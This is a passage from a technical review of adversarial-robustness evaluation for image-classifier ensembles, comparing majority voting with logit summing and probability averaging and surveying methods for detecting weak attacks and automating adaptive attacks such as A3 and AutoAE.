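Devvrit and colleagues tried to measure this diversity. They attacked the two networks in each pair separately and computed the cosine of the angle between the two changes to each image, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average was 0.485 for two TRADES networks trained from different random starts, 0.365 for TRADES and MART, and 0.2 for TRADES and the PGD-trained network. They took this as evidence that different training losses produce different weaknesses.

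The same measurements suggest another explanation. Two PGD-trained networks with the same loss and different random starts had an average cosine of only 0.24, almost as low as PGD paired with TRADES. Voting also helped PGD-trained networks, since a vote of three kept 54.15% under the best of five attacks, while a single network kept 49.1% under the best of three similar attacks. So a shared training loss doesn't rule out a benefit from voting, although the study's strongest attacks were not run on this ensemble.

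### How much the attack mattered

The vote scored 57.32% against AutoAttack aimed at whichever correct member was weakest at each step. Devvrit and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the logit sum and tested the resulting images on the vote, which was the usual way to attack a vote at the time. The vote scored 65.22% on those images. The 7.9-point difference between the two attacks is about three times the claimed gain of 2.5 points over the best member.

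With only the logit-sum attack, the vote would have appeared to beat its best member by more than 10 points. The problem was worse for ensembles with a PGD-trained member:

| Members of the vote | AutoAttack on the logit sum | AutoAttack on the weakest member | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES | 58.85% | 54.90% | 3.95 |
| Two TRADES, one PGD | 64.95% | 56.03% | 8.92 |
| PGD, MART, TRADES | 65.22% | 57.32% | 7.90 |

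Replacing one TRADES network with the less robust PGD-trained one appears to gain 6.1 points in the first column of scores but only 1.1 in the second, so most of the apparent benefit came from the attack. Because the PGD-trained member dominates the logit sum, the attack can succeed against the sum by fooling only that member.

The same thing happened when a PGD-trained network replaced one of three MART networks. The vote's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.28% under plain PGD on the logit sum, but only from 57% to 57.69% under the most effective of five attacks on each ensemble.

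For three TRADES networks, the choice of attack changes which combining rule looks better. The logit sum scored 56.4% under a direct AutoAttack. The majority vote scored 58.85% on images made to attack the logit sum, about 2.5 points above the logit sum's score, but 54.9% under the weakest-member attack, 1.5 points below it.

### How solid the 2.5-point gain is

The best member's score is also doubtful. Devvrit and colleagues list 54.86% for MART under both AutoAttack and PGD with the C&W loss, and 54.08% for TRADES under both. Two attacks are unlikely to agree to two decimals on both networks, so someone may have copied numbers from one table to the other. If the AutoAttack figures are the wrong ones, the members' real scores are unknown and may well be lower, in which case voting gains more than 2.5 points. FAB alone reduced MART to 54.13%, and the gain over that score would be 3.2 points.

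The vote's score may also be too high, because 57.32% is the result of the best single attack. Several other attacks came close, including Brendel and Bethge's attack (58.68%) and FAB (59.03%), both on the weakest member. If the attacks succeeded on partly different images, counting an image as broken when any attack succeeded would give a lower score. The 2.5-point gain would disappear if the other attacks broke one in 23 of the images that survived the best one. Scoring the members the same way would lower their scores too, so the net effect on the gain is unclear.

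The size of the allowed change is a smaller problem. The paper's introduction gives the limit as 8/255, but the experiments use 0.03, which is 7.65/255. The network from Mądry's group lost 41.5 points of accuracy between unaltered images and twenty steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255, or about 5 points for each 1/255. At that rate, the smaller limit would raise accuracy by almost 2 points.

The smaller limit hardly affects the comparison between the vote and its members, because it applied to all of them. It matters more for the claim that voting set a new record among defences trained without extra data. Devvrit and colleagues compare their best vote, which scored 59.84%, with the best such model on AutoAttack's public list, which scored 56.17% under the standard limit of 8/255. The easier test could account for about half of that 3.7-point lead.

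The 59.84% is also the highest score among all 35 possible trios from a pool of seven defences. Choosing the highest score favours robust trios, but also trios on which the attack happened to work badly. The best member of the winning trio, a TRADES variant called TRADES-AWP, scored 57.6% alone, so the gain from voting was again only a little over 2 points. Without TRADES-AWP in the pool, the best vote scored 59.2%, which is 4.3 points above MART.

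### The case against voting

Yu and colleagues tested several ensemble defences under all three combining rules. Their clearest comparison of voting with probability averaging uses three DVERGE members with additional adversarial training, at a limit of 0.03. The real vote has no gradient, so they ran the standard attacks on a softened vote.

| Attack | Majority vote | Probability averaging | Lead of the vote |
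|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55.35% | 44.85% | +10.50 |
| AutoAttack | 39.97% | 42.70% | −2.73 |
| MORA | 38.24% | 42.65% | −4.41 |

Voting looked much more robust than averaging under PGD, but averaging did better under AutoAttack. This reversal appears even without an attack designed by Yu and colleagues, but only when AutoAttack is given a softened vote instead of the raw vote counts.

The reversal happened because PGD overstated the two scores by different amounts. If $a$ is a measured accuracy, $r$ the true robust accuracy and $s = a - r$ the overstatement, then

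$$a_{\text{vote}} - a_{\text{avg}} = (r_{\text{vote}} - r_{\text{avg}}) + (s_{\text{vote}} - s_{\text{avg}}).$$

Replacing PGD with MORA lowered the vote's score by 17.1 points and the average's by 2.2, so PGD had overstated the vote's robustness by at least 17.1 points. PGD could differentiate the average directly but had to attack the vote through a surrogate, where it was much less effective, so running it for the same number of steps on both rules did not test them equally hard.

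The MORA results do not prove that averaging is better, because both scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The vote could still be ahead if MORA missed many more adversarial examples for the average than for the vote. But the average's score fell by only 0.05 points between AutoAttack and MORA, while the vote's fell by 1.73, so if one score is still much too high, it is more likely to be the vote's. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since each score has a standard error of about half a point on 10,000 test images.

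With eight adversarially trained DVERGE members instead of three, voting was less robust than averaging even under PGD. Across the defences Yu and colleagues tested, the logit sum was usually the most robust of the three rules. Many of those comparisons have little practical meaning, though, because MORA reduced most of the ensembles' accuracy to zero or nearly zero at a limit of 0.02 on CIFAR-10.

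*Synergy-of-Experts* (2022) points out that a vote cannot return the right answer when only a minority of members has it, unless the wrong members disagree among themselves. The paper instead proposes training each member to cover weaknesses of the others, so that one correct member can be enough.

### Do the two papers conflict?

The two papers compare voting against different rules. Devvrit and colleagues found that voting beat summing logits, but they report no result for probability averaging. Their explanation is that one overconfident member dominates the sum. This applies much less to probability averaging, because the softmax limits how much any member can contribute.

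The members also differ. The PGD-trained network was 7 to 8 points less robust than the two networks it was combined with, whereas DVERGE trains all its members together and in the same way. When Devvrit and colleagues used more similar members, voting lost most or all of its advantage:

| Members | Vote | Alternative rule | Lead of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, MART, TRADES | 57.32% | 51.9%, logit sum | +5.4 |
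| Best trios from five similarly robust defences | 59.17% | 57.9%, logit sum | +1.3 |
| Three TRADES | 54.9% | 56.4%, logit sum | −1.5 |
| Three DVERGE, under AutoAttack | 39.97% | 42.70%, averaging | −2.7 |
| Three DVERGE, under MORA | 38.24% | 42.65%, averaging | −4.4 |

The second row compares the best of ten votes with the best of about twenty logit sums, so the two may use different trios.

A geometric example shows why similarity could matter this much. Three members choose between two classes, and each member's margin falls at a steady rate as the image moves in that member's own direction. The three directions are perpendicular, and moving the image a distance of 1 in a member's direction is just enough to fool that member. Distance is measured in a straight line.

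To fool the vote, the attacker has to fool two members, so the image must move 1 in each of two perpendicular directions, a total distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. To fool the logit sum, the attacker has to bring the total margin from 3 down to 0. The best direction lowers the total by $\sqrt{3}$ per unit of distance, so the image must move $3/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. In this case the logit sum is harder to fool than the vote.

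Now multiply the third member's logits by $k$. The vote stays the same, but the distance needed to fool the logit sum becomes

$$\frac{2 + k}{\sqrt{2 + k^2}}.$$

| Third member's logits multiplied by | Distance to fool the logit sum | Distance to fool the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.41 |

Voting becomes the better rule once the third member's logits are more than four times as large as the others'. If that member is also easier to fool, so that a distance of 0.5 is enough, voting becomes better at a factor of about 2.6. The ensemble with the PGD-trained member resembles this second case, because that member was the least robust and also dominated the sum.

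With more members of equal strength, voting falls further behind averaging. With nine members, an attacker can win the vote by fooling five, which takes a distance of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, while fooling the logit sum takes $\sqrt{9}$, or 3. That fits the poor result for voting with eight DVERGE members. The exact thresholds don't carry over to real networks, because those have curved boundaries and partly shared weaknesses, and because CIFAR-10 attacks usually limit the largest change to any pixel value instead of the straight-line distance.

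The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Voting protects an ensemble from a member whose scores are far too large, but it discards information when all members have scores on a similar scale. A developer could also deal with an oversized member by shrinking its logits, averaging probabilities or leaving it out. Devvrit and colleagues showed that summing logits was a poor choice for their three networks, but they did not show that voting was the best choice.

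For those three networks, the vote's 5.4-point lead over the logit sum will probably survive stronger attacks, since the vote's score already comes from AutoAttack aimed at individual members. On the DVERGE ensemble, switching from AutoAttack on the softened vote to MORA lowered the score by only 1.7 points. A similar drop here would leave the vote ahead of the sum but remove most of its 2.5-point gain over MART. This is a rough guess, because the attacks and members differ.

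### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a MORA test of the PGD, MART and TRADES ensemble or repeated either comparison. In 2025, Yu and colleagues still cited the MORA paper as evidence that standard attacks overestimate the robustness of ensembles. *Learning from Peers* (2025) proposes a way to train robust ensembles. It defines an ensemble as the average of its members' probabilities and trains against attacks on that average.

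The closest recent comparison concerns network intrusion detection, where classifiers detect attacks in computer traffic. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that adversarial examples made on other models succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote and 55% of the time against probability averaging. The success rate against single models was 56%, so neither rule helped much. The attacker never differentiates the ensemble in such a test, so the vote gets no advantage from its missing gradient. But transferred examples are a weak test of both rules, and results on traffic data may not hold for images.

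*CEAR* (2026) tests two voting mechanisms on ensembles that add noise to their members' logits, and reports that the better mechanism depends on the models' confidence and on how far the attacker may change the input. The geometric example would predict the dependence on confidence. However, the noise is designed to obscure the gradients, and the evaluation uses only part of AutoAttack, so some of the differences between the mechanisms may come from how badly the attack worked on each.

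A more useful experiment would test the ensemble of PGD, MART and TRADES networks under all three combining rules at exactly 8/255. Each rule would need its own version of MORA and of the weakest-member attack, and an image would count as robust only if every attack on that rule failed. The training methods for all three networks are public, so another group could rebuild the ensemble even without the original weights.

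## How can an evaluator tell that an attack was too weak?

Evaluators can often detect a weak attack without building a better one. They change the test conditions so that they know roughly what a competent attack would achieve, then check whether theirs achieves it. If the attack falls short, its results shouldn't be trusted, though passing a check removes only one reason for doubt.

### Removing the limit

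The simplest check is to run the attack again with no limit on how far the image may change. The attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to 0%.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) ran attacks of this kind on classifiers that decide whether someone has filled in a bubble on a US paper ballot. Each classifier is a single undefended network rather than a voting ensemble. Against a small network called ResNet-20, PGD and MIM, a similar iterative attack with momentum, each still left 16.6% accuracy with an unlimited budget, and APGD left 64.4%. Against a second ResNet-20, trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, all three attacks left accuracy at 100%.

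The networks' overconfidence had weakened the attack. For one image, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so far apart that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero. When Mahmood and colleagues replaced this loss with the gap between the two logits, APGD with an unlimited budget reduced the accuracy of both networks to 0%.

A failed check does not always mean that the score at the usual limit is wrong. The original attack was broken on both networks. At 8/255, the new loss reduced the first network's accuracy from 30.4% to 0%, but the second network's accuracy stayed at 100%.

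Passing the unlimited-budget test is weak evidence that an attack is strong enough, because adversarial examples are very easy to find with an unlimited budget. For voting ensembles, evaluators should count only 0% accuracy as a pass, since an attack can lower accuracy a lot without searching. If PGD runs on raw vote counts with an unlimited random start, it replaces the image with noise and then never moves. An ensemble that classifies all noise as "frog" would then score about 10% on CIFAR-10.

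### Raising the limit and the effort

True robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation limit grows, so if measured accuracy rises, the attack was too weak at the larger limit. On the first ballot network, accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was 16.8% at 4/255, 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. The last two figures must be too high, because true robust accuracy at those limits is at most 16.8%. On a larger network, VGG-16, measured accuracy fell to 0% at 64/255 and then rose to 45.3% at 255/255.

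Accuracy that rises with perturbation size can also mean that the attack didn't account for the whole system. Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned attacked images of empty bubbles, cleaned up the scans with a denoising network and passed them to the classifier. ResNet-20 labelled 96.2% correctly at a perturbation size of 16/255 and 99.6% at 32/255. The attack was computed from the classifier's weights alone, without modelling the printer, scanner or denoiser.

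A steady fall in accuracy as the perturbation limit grows is weak evidence that an attack was strong enough. Verma and Swami's output-code ensemble showed such a fall, although their attack was far too weak.

Evaluators should also give the attack more steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy is still falling when the compute budget runs out, the measured accuracy is too high by an unknown amount. If it has levelled off, the attack may have converged while optimising the wrong objective, as PGD did against the randomised BAT pairs, where ten restarts changed almost nothing. An attack on raw vote counts passes this check trivially because none of its steps lowers accuracy.

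### Comparing a transferred attack with a direct one

An attack that follows the defence's own gradients uses better information than one transferred from another model, so it should reduce accuracy more. If the transferred attack reduces accuracy more instead, the defence's gradients are probably misleading.

This happened with the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports that direct PGD left 54.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while adversarial images transferred from the copy without CrossMax reduced it to 32.6%.

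They also plotted the loss over a plane in image space, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other perpendicular to it. The surface was covered in spikes when every query used fresh noise. It became much smoother when they fixed the noise, which showed that randomness was part of the problem. For raw vote counts, the same plot would show flat regions separated by sudden jumps.

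Gradient attacks can't target a plain vote directly, so the evaluator has to compare attacks on surrogates for it. An attack on the whole ensemble is too weak if it does worse than one that targets only a few members. If it does at least as well, both surrogates may still be poor.

### Planting an adversarial example

The checks so far can miss an attack that works reasonably well but not well enough. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann and colleagues propose a harder test. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then see whether the attack finds it. For an ordinary network the test works like this:

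1. Take a test image and draw two sets of random variations, one well inside the limit and one exactly at the limit.
2. Run both sets through all layers except the last, which stay as they were.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. It should put the original image and the inner set in class 0 and the outer set in class 1.
4. Skip this image if the new layer makes any mistake on these points. If it makes none, every outer point is an adversarial example.
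5. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, because some attacks fail only on very large or very small logits.
6. Run the original attack and record whether it finds an image of class 1 within the limit.
7. Try about as many random images as the attack made queries, and record whether any of them succeeds.

The attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images and random guessing does much worse. If guessing does nearly as well, the test is too easy. The evaluator can make it harder by adding inner points, planting fewer outer points or moving the new decision boundary closer to the outer points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack doesn't reach that point on any version, it fails the test.

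The test flagged eleven of thirteen published defences whose original evaluations are now known to be flawed. In the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With those statistics frozen and 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy fell from a published 60.15% to 1% or less. The original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere also failed the test, with a success rate of 60%.

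One of the two flawed evaluations that passed the planted-example test came from Sen and colleagues, presumably for their voting ensemble EMPIR. Their attack moved each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it could correct the mistake on images that the classifier already got wrong. The test cannot reveal this error because the modified classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing meant little.

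An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence. Four of the improved attacks that had exposed the thirteen defences scored below 95% on the test. Against a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, for example, the original PGD attack reduced accuracy to 32.32%, APGD to 8.16% and FAB to 0.71%. Only FAB kept finding the planted examples as the test became harder.

### How the test would change for a vote

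Zimmermann and colleagues adapted their test to Verma and Swami's ensemble by training a set of two-class outputs in place of the original ones. For a majority vote, the evaluator would replace the last layer of every member and keep the voting rule. The main choice is how many members the planted example should fool:

| | Inner points | Outer points, easy version | Outer points, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
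| Member 1 | class 0 | class 1 | class 1 |
| Member 2 | class 0 | class 1 | class 1 |
| Member 3 | class 0 | class 1 | class 0 |
| Vote | class 0 | class 1 | class 1 |

In the easy version, all three members change their answer at the planted point. An attack on the logit sum would probably find this point, even if it is poor at fooling the real ensemble. In the hard version, only two members change their answer there. If the third member's logits are large, the logit sum stays in class 0 at the planted point, and an attack that follows the sum may never reach it.

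The evaluator should vary which member stays correct from image to image. Each member's logits should be rescaled separately, because rescaling them all to a common range would remove the overconfident members that make attacks on a logit sum fail. The random search should run on the vote. An attack that receives only raw vote counts will probably do about as well as that random search, and so fail.

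Even the hard version leaves out part of the problem, because with two classes and three members, votes cannot tie and the fooled members cannot split their votes between different wrong classes. AutoAttack's DLR losses also need at least three classes, or four for the targeted version, so the evaluator has to replace them and tests a slightly different attack. A pass therefore shows that the attack can fool a bare majority in a simplified problem.

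### Signs of failure inside the attack

A planted example shows that an attack is weak without showing why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for the cause in the attack's own records. They define six indicators and suggest a fix for each:

| Indicator | Alarm | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth approximation on the backward pass (BPDA) |
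| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average across 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradients (EOT) |
| Silent success | The last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the classifier | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
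| Transfer failure | The image fools the surrogate but not the real defence | Build a better surrogate or change the loss |
| Unlimited attack fails | The attack fails even with no limit | Change the loss |

The first two checks need only a few images, and the evaluator runs them before the main attack. The next three use the main attack's results. If all five checks pass and the main attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unlimited attack on a small sample.

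Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on defences with known flaws, using 100 images for each. For the ensemble by Pang and colleagues, the attack's loss was still improving on every image after the original ten steps. Running the attack for 100 steps reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. The indicators detected no problem with the attacks on an undefended network, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

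Like a vote, the compression step in a JPEG-based defence has no usable gradient. The original evaluation attacked the network without this step. On 78% of the images, the attack fooled the undefended network but not the defended one, which kept 74% accuracy. An attack that approximated the missing gradients reduced the defended network's accuracy to about 1%.

For a majority vote, the transfer-failure indicator is the most informative of the six. The unavailable-gradients indicator always triggers on raw vote counts and stops triggering once the attack uses a surrogate, even if the surrogate is poor. The incomplete-optimisation indicator divides the recent improvement in the loss by the total improvement. If the vote count stays constant, this ratio is 0/0, which most software would not flag as a failure.

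In Devvrit and colleagues' tests of an ensemble of PGD-trained, MART and TRADES networks, AutoAttack on the logit sum fooled the sum on 48.1% of images but the vote on only 34.8%. If both figures come from the same attacked images, the attack failed to transfer from the sum to the vote on at least 13.3% of all images. That alone would have been a reason to try another attack, and the weakest-member attack did fool the vote more often, on 42.7% of images.

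Silent success may explain another oddity in their results. When the attacks targeted the logit sum, the vote's accuracy was 65.22% under AutoAttack and 63.18% under plain PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD on the other two ensembles they tested it on. Pintor and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool its target. When the target is a surrogate, this discards altered images that might have fooled the real defence. They also found a related fault in four widely used attack libraries, whose PGD code returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded.

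The unlimited-attack indicator also triggered on five adversarially trained models from RobustBench and leading conferences, for two to five of the ten images tested on each. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong, because they did not present a better attack on these models, and the second ballot network failed the same check without its score at 8/255 changing. They also state that a stronger attack may still exist when none of the six indicators triggers.

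### Attacks that need only the label

All the indicators examine gradient attacks. A label-only attack avoids gradients altogether, so it runs on any vote without a surrogate. It relies on the distance to the decision boundary, which can change gradually even though the label does not. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes how researchers recast the problem as a search for the best direction $\theta$. The distance to the boundary in that direction is

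$$g(\theta) = \min\{r > 0 : f(x + r\theta) \neq y\}.$$

With $\theta$ scaled so that its largest entry is 1, the attack succeeds under an L-infinity limit once $g(\theta) \le \epsilon$. Suppose three members switch to the same wrong class at distances of 5, 9 and 20 along one direction. The vote then switches at 9, the median. A slightly different direction might reduce that distance to 8.6, and the attack can measure this progress even though the vote count at the original image has not changed.

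The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise. It takes a random step along the boundary and then a small step towards the original image. The attack keeps the new image if the classifier still gets it wrong, and otherwise tries again. It adjusts the step sizes as it goes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that finding one good adversarial example this way can take hundreds of thousands of updates.

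Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by estimating a gradient direction from labels. As *Back in Black* (2021) explains, the attack first adds noise until the label changes, and then finds the boundary by binary search, which halves the remaining interval with each query. At the boundary, it nudges the image in $B$ random directions $u_b$ and averages them:

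$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u_b,$$

where $\phi_b$ is +1 if the nudged image gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the right one. The average points towards the wrong side of the boundary. The attack moves in that direction, searches for the boundary again and repeats.

Each estimate of the gradient direction takes many queries because an image has so many pixel values. For a flat boundary and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.14 with 100 queries, 0.41 with 1,000 and 0.82 with 10,000. A white-box attacker gets the exact gradient of a differentiable model from one forward and one backward pass.

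*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) is designed for L-infinity limits and does not estimate gradients. It considers only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. To try new directions, it reverses the change in large blocks of values, then in smaller ones. It queries each new direction once at the shortest distance found so far, and runs a binary search only if the classifier is wrong there. *ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by comparing two directions at the same distance. If only one fools the classifier, that direction is better, so the attack doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly.

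Even an efficient label-only attack takes a lot of compute on an ensemble. With 10,000 queries per image, attacking a three-member ensemble on 10,000 images takes 300 million forward passes. A 100-step surrogate attack takes 3 million forward passes and as many backward ones. If the ensemble breaks ties or draws members at random, the label-only attack needs even more passes. Its binary search relies on every answer, so the evaluator has to repeat each query and use the most frequent label.

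### What it means when a label-only attack wins or loses

If a label-only attack leaves lower accuracy than a gradient attack at the same limit, gradient masking is likely, because the gradient attack found fewer adversarial examples despite using more information. Chen proposed RayS partly to detect this, and reports that on some recent defences it left accuracy up to 28 points lower than PGD did. RobustBench uses a similar warning based on Square, which needs scores but no gradients.

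Devvrit and colleagues ran RayS on about 2,500 random images to show that their results did not depend on gradient masking:

| Members of the vote | RayS | AutoAttack on the logit sum | AutoAttack on the weakest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES | 62.6% | 58.85% | 54.90% |
| Two TRADES, one PGD | 61.6% | 64.95% | 56.03% |
| PGD, MART, TRADES | 62.57% | 65.22% | 57.32% |

On the two ensembles with a PGD-trained member, RayS beat AutoAttack run on the logit sum by about 3 points. The RayS scores have a standard error of about 1 point, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It gives an evaluator good reason to distrust the logit sum.

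A gradient attack can beat RayS and still be too weak. On the three TRADES networks, the logit-sum attack beat RayS by almost 4 points, but the weakest-member attack then lowered robust accuracy by another 4 points. Likewise, the weakest-member attack beat RayS in the last row, but a stronger attack might still lower the 57.32% reported there.

### REGroup: gradient-free attacks on the wrong target

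A gradient-free attack is useful as a check only if it attacks the defence itself. Tiwari, Madan and colleagues (2020), in *REGroup*, seem to have overlooked this. In their defence, the last five layers of an ordinary trained network vote on the class. Each layer ranks all the classes twice, once from its positive signals and once from its negative signals. In each ranking, a class gets one point for every class below it (the Borda count), and the class with the most points overall wins. The points change only when two classes swap places, so the final score has no more usable gradient than a majority vote.

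To rule out gradient masking in REGroup, Tiwari and colleagues used three attacks that do not need the model's gradients. SPSA estimates gradients from small random changes to the image, the Boundary Attack uses the model's predicted labels, and a spatial attack rotates and shifts the image. On ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet pictures, REGroup kept 71% accuracy under SPSA, 50% under the Boundary Attack and 36% under the spatial attack, compared with 48% under the gradient-based attack PGD. They concluded that the defence was not masking its gradients.

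However, the network's ordinary output had 0% accuracy under all of these attacks, because the test of REGroup included only images that had already fooled that output. The attacks had evidently targeted the undefended network, and the altered images were then transferred to the vote. Comparing PGD with SPSA in this way can reveal gradient masking in the undefended network, where nobody suspected it, but not in REGroup. The three attacks also changed images in different ways and by different amounts, so their scores are hard to compare.

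The REGroup paper also cites the steady fall in accuracy at larger perturbation limits as a sign that there is no gradient masking, but a transferred attack can produce the same decline. A proper check would run a label-only attack on REGroup's final answer. At the reported 0.13 seconds per image on a GPU, 10,000 queries would take about 22 minutes, so attacking 100 images would take a day and a half, or less if several were processed at once. A white-box attacker could also replace the rankings with a smooth approximation, since the layer scores behind them are differentiable.

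### Members trained without gradients

In some ensembles, even the individual networks have no useful gradient. *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks on 01 loss sign activation neural network ensemble* (2024) uses such ensembles. Each hidden unit outputs only +1 or −1, and training minimises the 0-1 loss, which counts errors. Neither the activation nor the loss has a usable gradient, so the training algorithm changes a few weights at a time and keeps the changes that lower the loss.

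Most of the evidence for their robustness comes from their inventors. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) reports a test on two CIFAR-10 classes with a perturbation limit of 0.0625, about 16/255. A 0-1 loss network lost 27 points of accuracy, while a similar network with an ordinary loss lost 83. This difference measures robustness only if the attack worked equally well on both networks, and the 0-1 loss network's lack of a gradient could have prevented that.

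*Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) adds that attacks through a substitute model, trained to imitate the target, are far less effective on 0-1 loss networks than on ordinary ones. This may only be because the substitute imitated the target poorly. The paper also finds that fooling a 0-1 loss network takes a larger minimum change to the image, but a weak attack can miss smaller changes that would work and so overstate the minimum.

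Attacks that differentiate each member do not work directly on a vote among networks whose hidden units jump from −1 to +1. An attacker who knows the weights can replace each jump with a smooth curve on the backward pass. The attacker can also run RayS or HopSkipJump on the unmodified ensemble, since these attacks use only the final label. An evaluation needs both approaches, because the smooth curve may give poor gradients for a network that never trained with one, and a label-only search may run out of queries.

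## Can the search for an adaptive attack be automated?

The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the time and skill put into it, which vary widely between defences. Inventors may spend an afternoon attacking their own defence, while a specialist may spend weeks on it, but most defences never face a specialist. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, identified 211 distinct published defences with public code, but count only a little over thirty that later work has broken. They add that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to take on eight or more at once. A defence can therefore keep a high score because nobody has tried hard to lower it. An automated search could reduce this unfairness by giving every defence the same treatment.

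In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the particular defence. They based this on thirteen defences they had just broken. Some strategies worked on several of these, but none would have worked on all of them. Nearly all of the original papers had also included some kind of adaptive attack, so following a known method had already failed. Someone had to read the code and work out which part of the defence was making the attack fail.

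### Searching over the parts of known attacks

In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, drew a different lesson from the same thirteen attacks. The combinations differed from one defence to the next, but the parts recurred, so a program could search for the right combination. Their tool, A3, chooses among three kinds of parts:

- **Attack algorithms.** There are eight, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square, each with its own settings, such as the number of steps, random starts and averaging over a defence's randomness.
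- **Losses.** There are five basic losses, among them cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio. Each can push the image away from the true class, towards a chosen wrong class, or both, and can use either logits or probabilities.
- **Changes to the network.** A3 can delete a layer if its input and output have the same size. It can also keep the layer and replace only its backward pass (BPDA), using the identity function or one of two small networks that it trains to imitate the layer.

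The search runs as follows.

1. Try every possible deletion and replacement with a default attack, APGD on cross-entropy, and keep the version of the network that is easiest to fool.
2. Run 64 candidate attacks on 100 images. A statistical model uses the results so far to propose the next candidate.
3. Keep the best 16 and run them on 200 images, then keep the best 4 and run them on 400, then keep the best one.
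4. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

The altered network is only a surrogate, so A3 tests every resulting image on the original defence.

Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. Both attacks used the same BPDA replacements for the non-differentiable defences. A3 broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the images on ten defences and did about equally well on the other fourteen. The table lists the accuracy of five of the defences under each attack.

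| Defence | AutoAttack | A3, usual budget | A3, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% |
| Discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues, adversarially trained | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
| Adversarially trained network with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | not run |
| Network by Grathwohl and colleagues with two obfuscating layers | 15.27% | 5.24% | not run |
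| Adversarially trained network by Gowal and colleagues | 62.80% | 62.79% | not run |

The fourth row is a useful check because the network's true robustness is nearly known. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 5.15% before JPEG compression and a layer that distorts the outputs were added. Adding them appeared to raise accuracy under attack by 10 points. A3 deleted the distorting layer and removed almost all of that gain.

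Because they tried every replacement, Yao and colleagues also had less need to guess which would work best. Against a defence that encodes pixel values in a non-differentiable way, the identity function left 18.5% accuracy and the larger imitation network left 3.7%. Against one JPEG defence, the identity function worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9% for the network.

A3's reported speed-ups compare only the time to run the finished attacks. With search time included, A3 took longer than AutoAttack on every defence. Its attacks also did not always match those designed by experts. Against a detector by Hu and colleagues, A3 reduced accuracy to 3.07%, while an attack that Tramèr's group had designed by hand reduced it to 0%. In another test, experts had used an algorithm to reduce a defence's accuracy to 0.16%. Yao and colleagues removed that algorithm from the search space,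 and A3 found a different attack that reduced accuracy to 2.31%.

Yao and colleagues themselves say that inventing a truly new attack could not be automated at the time, so the two papers disagree less than their wording suggests. A program can recombine known parts of attacks, which covers much of what experts did in 2020, but people have to supply those parts.

### Building a set of attacks automatically

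*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2023) introduces AutoAE, which automates the narrower task of choosing which attacks go into a fixed suite and how many steps each one gets. AutoAE starts with an empty suite. In each round, it adds the combination of attack and step count (out of eight possible counts) that breaks the most additional images per step. It stops when no addition breaks more images or the total would exceed 1,000 steps.

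For L-infinity limits, the method produced a set of four attacks with 633 steps in total. Liu and colleagues built this set against a single, rather dated adversarially trained network, then ran it and a similar set for L2 limits on 45 leading RobustBench defences without further tuning. For 29 of the defences, they measured a lower accuracy than any previously published.

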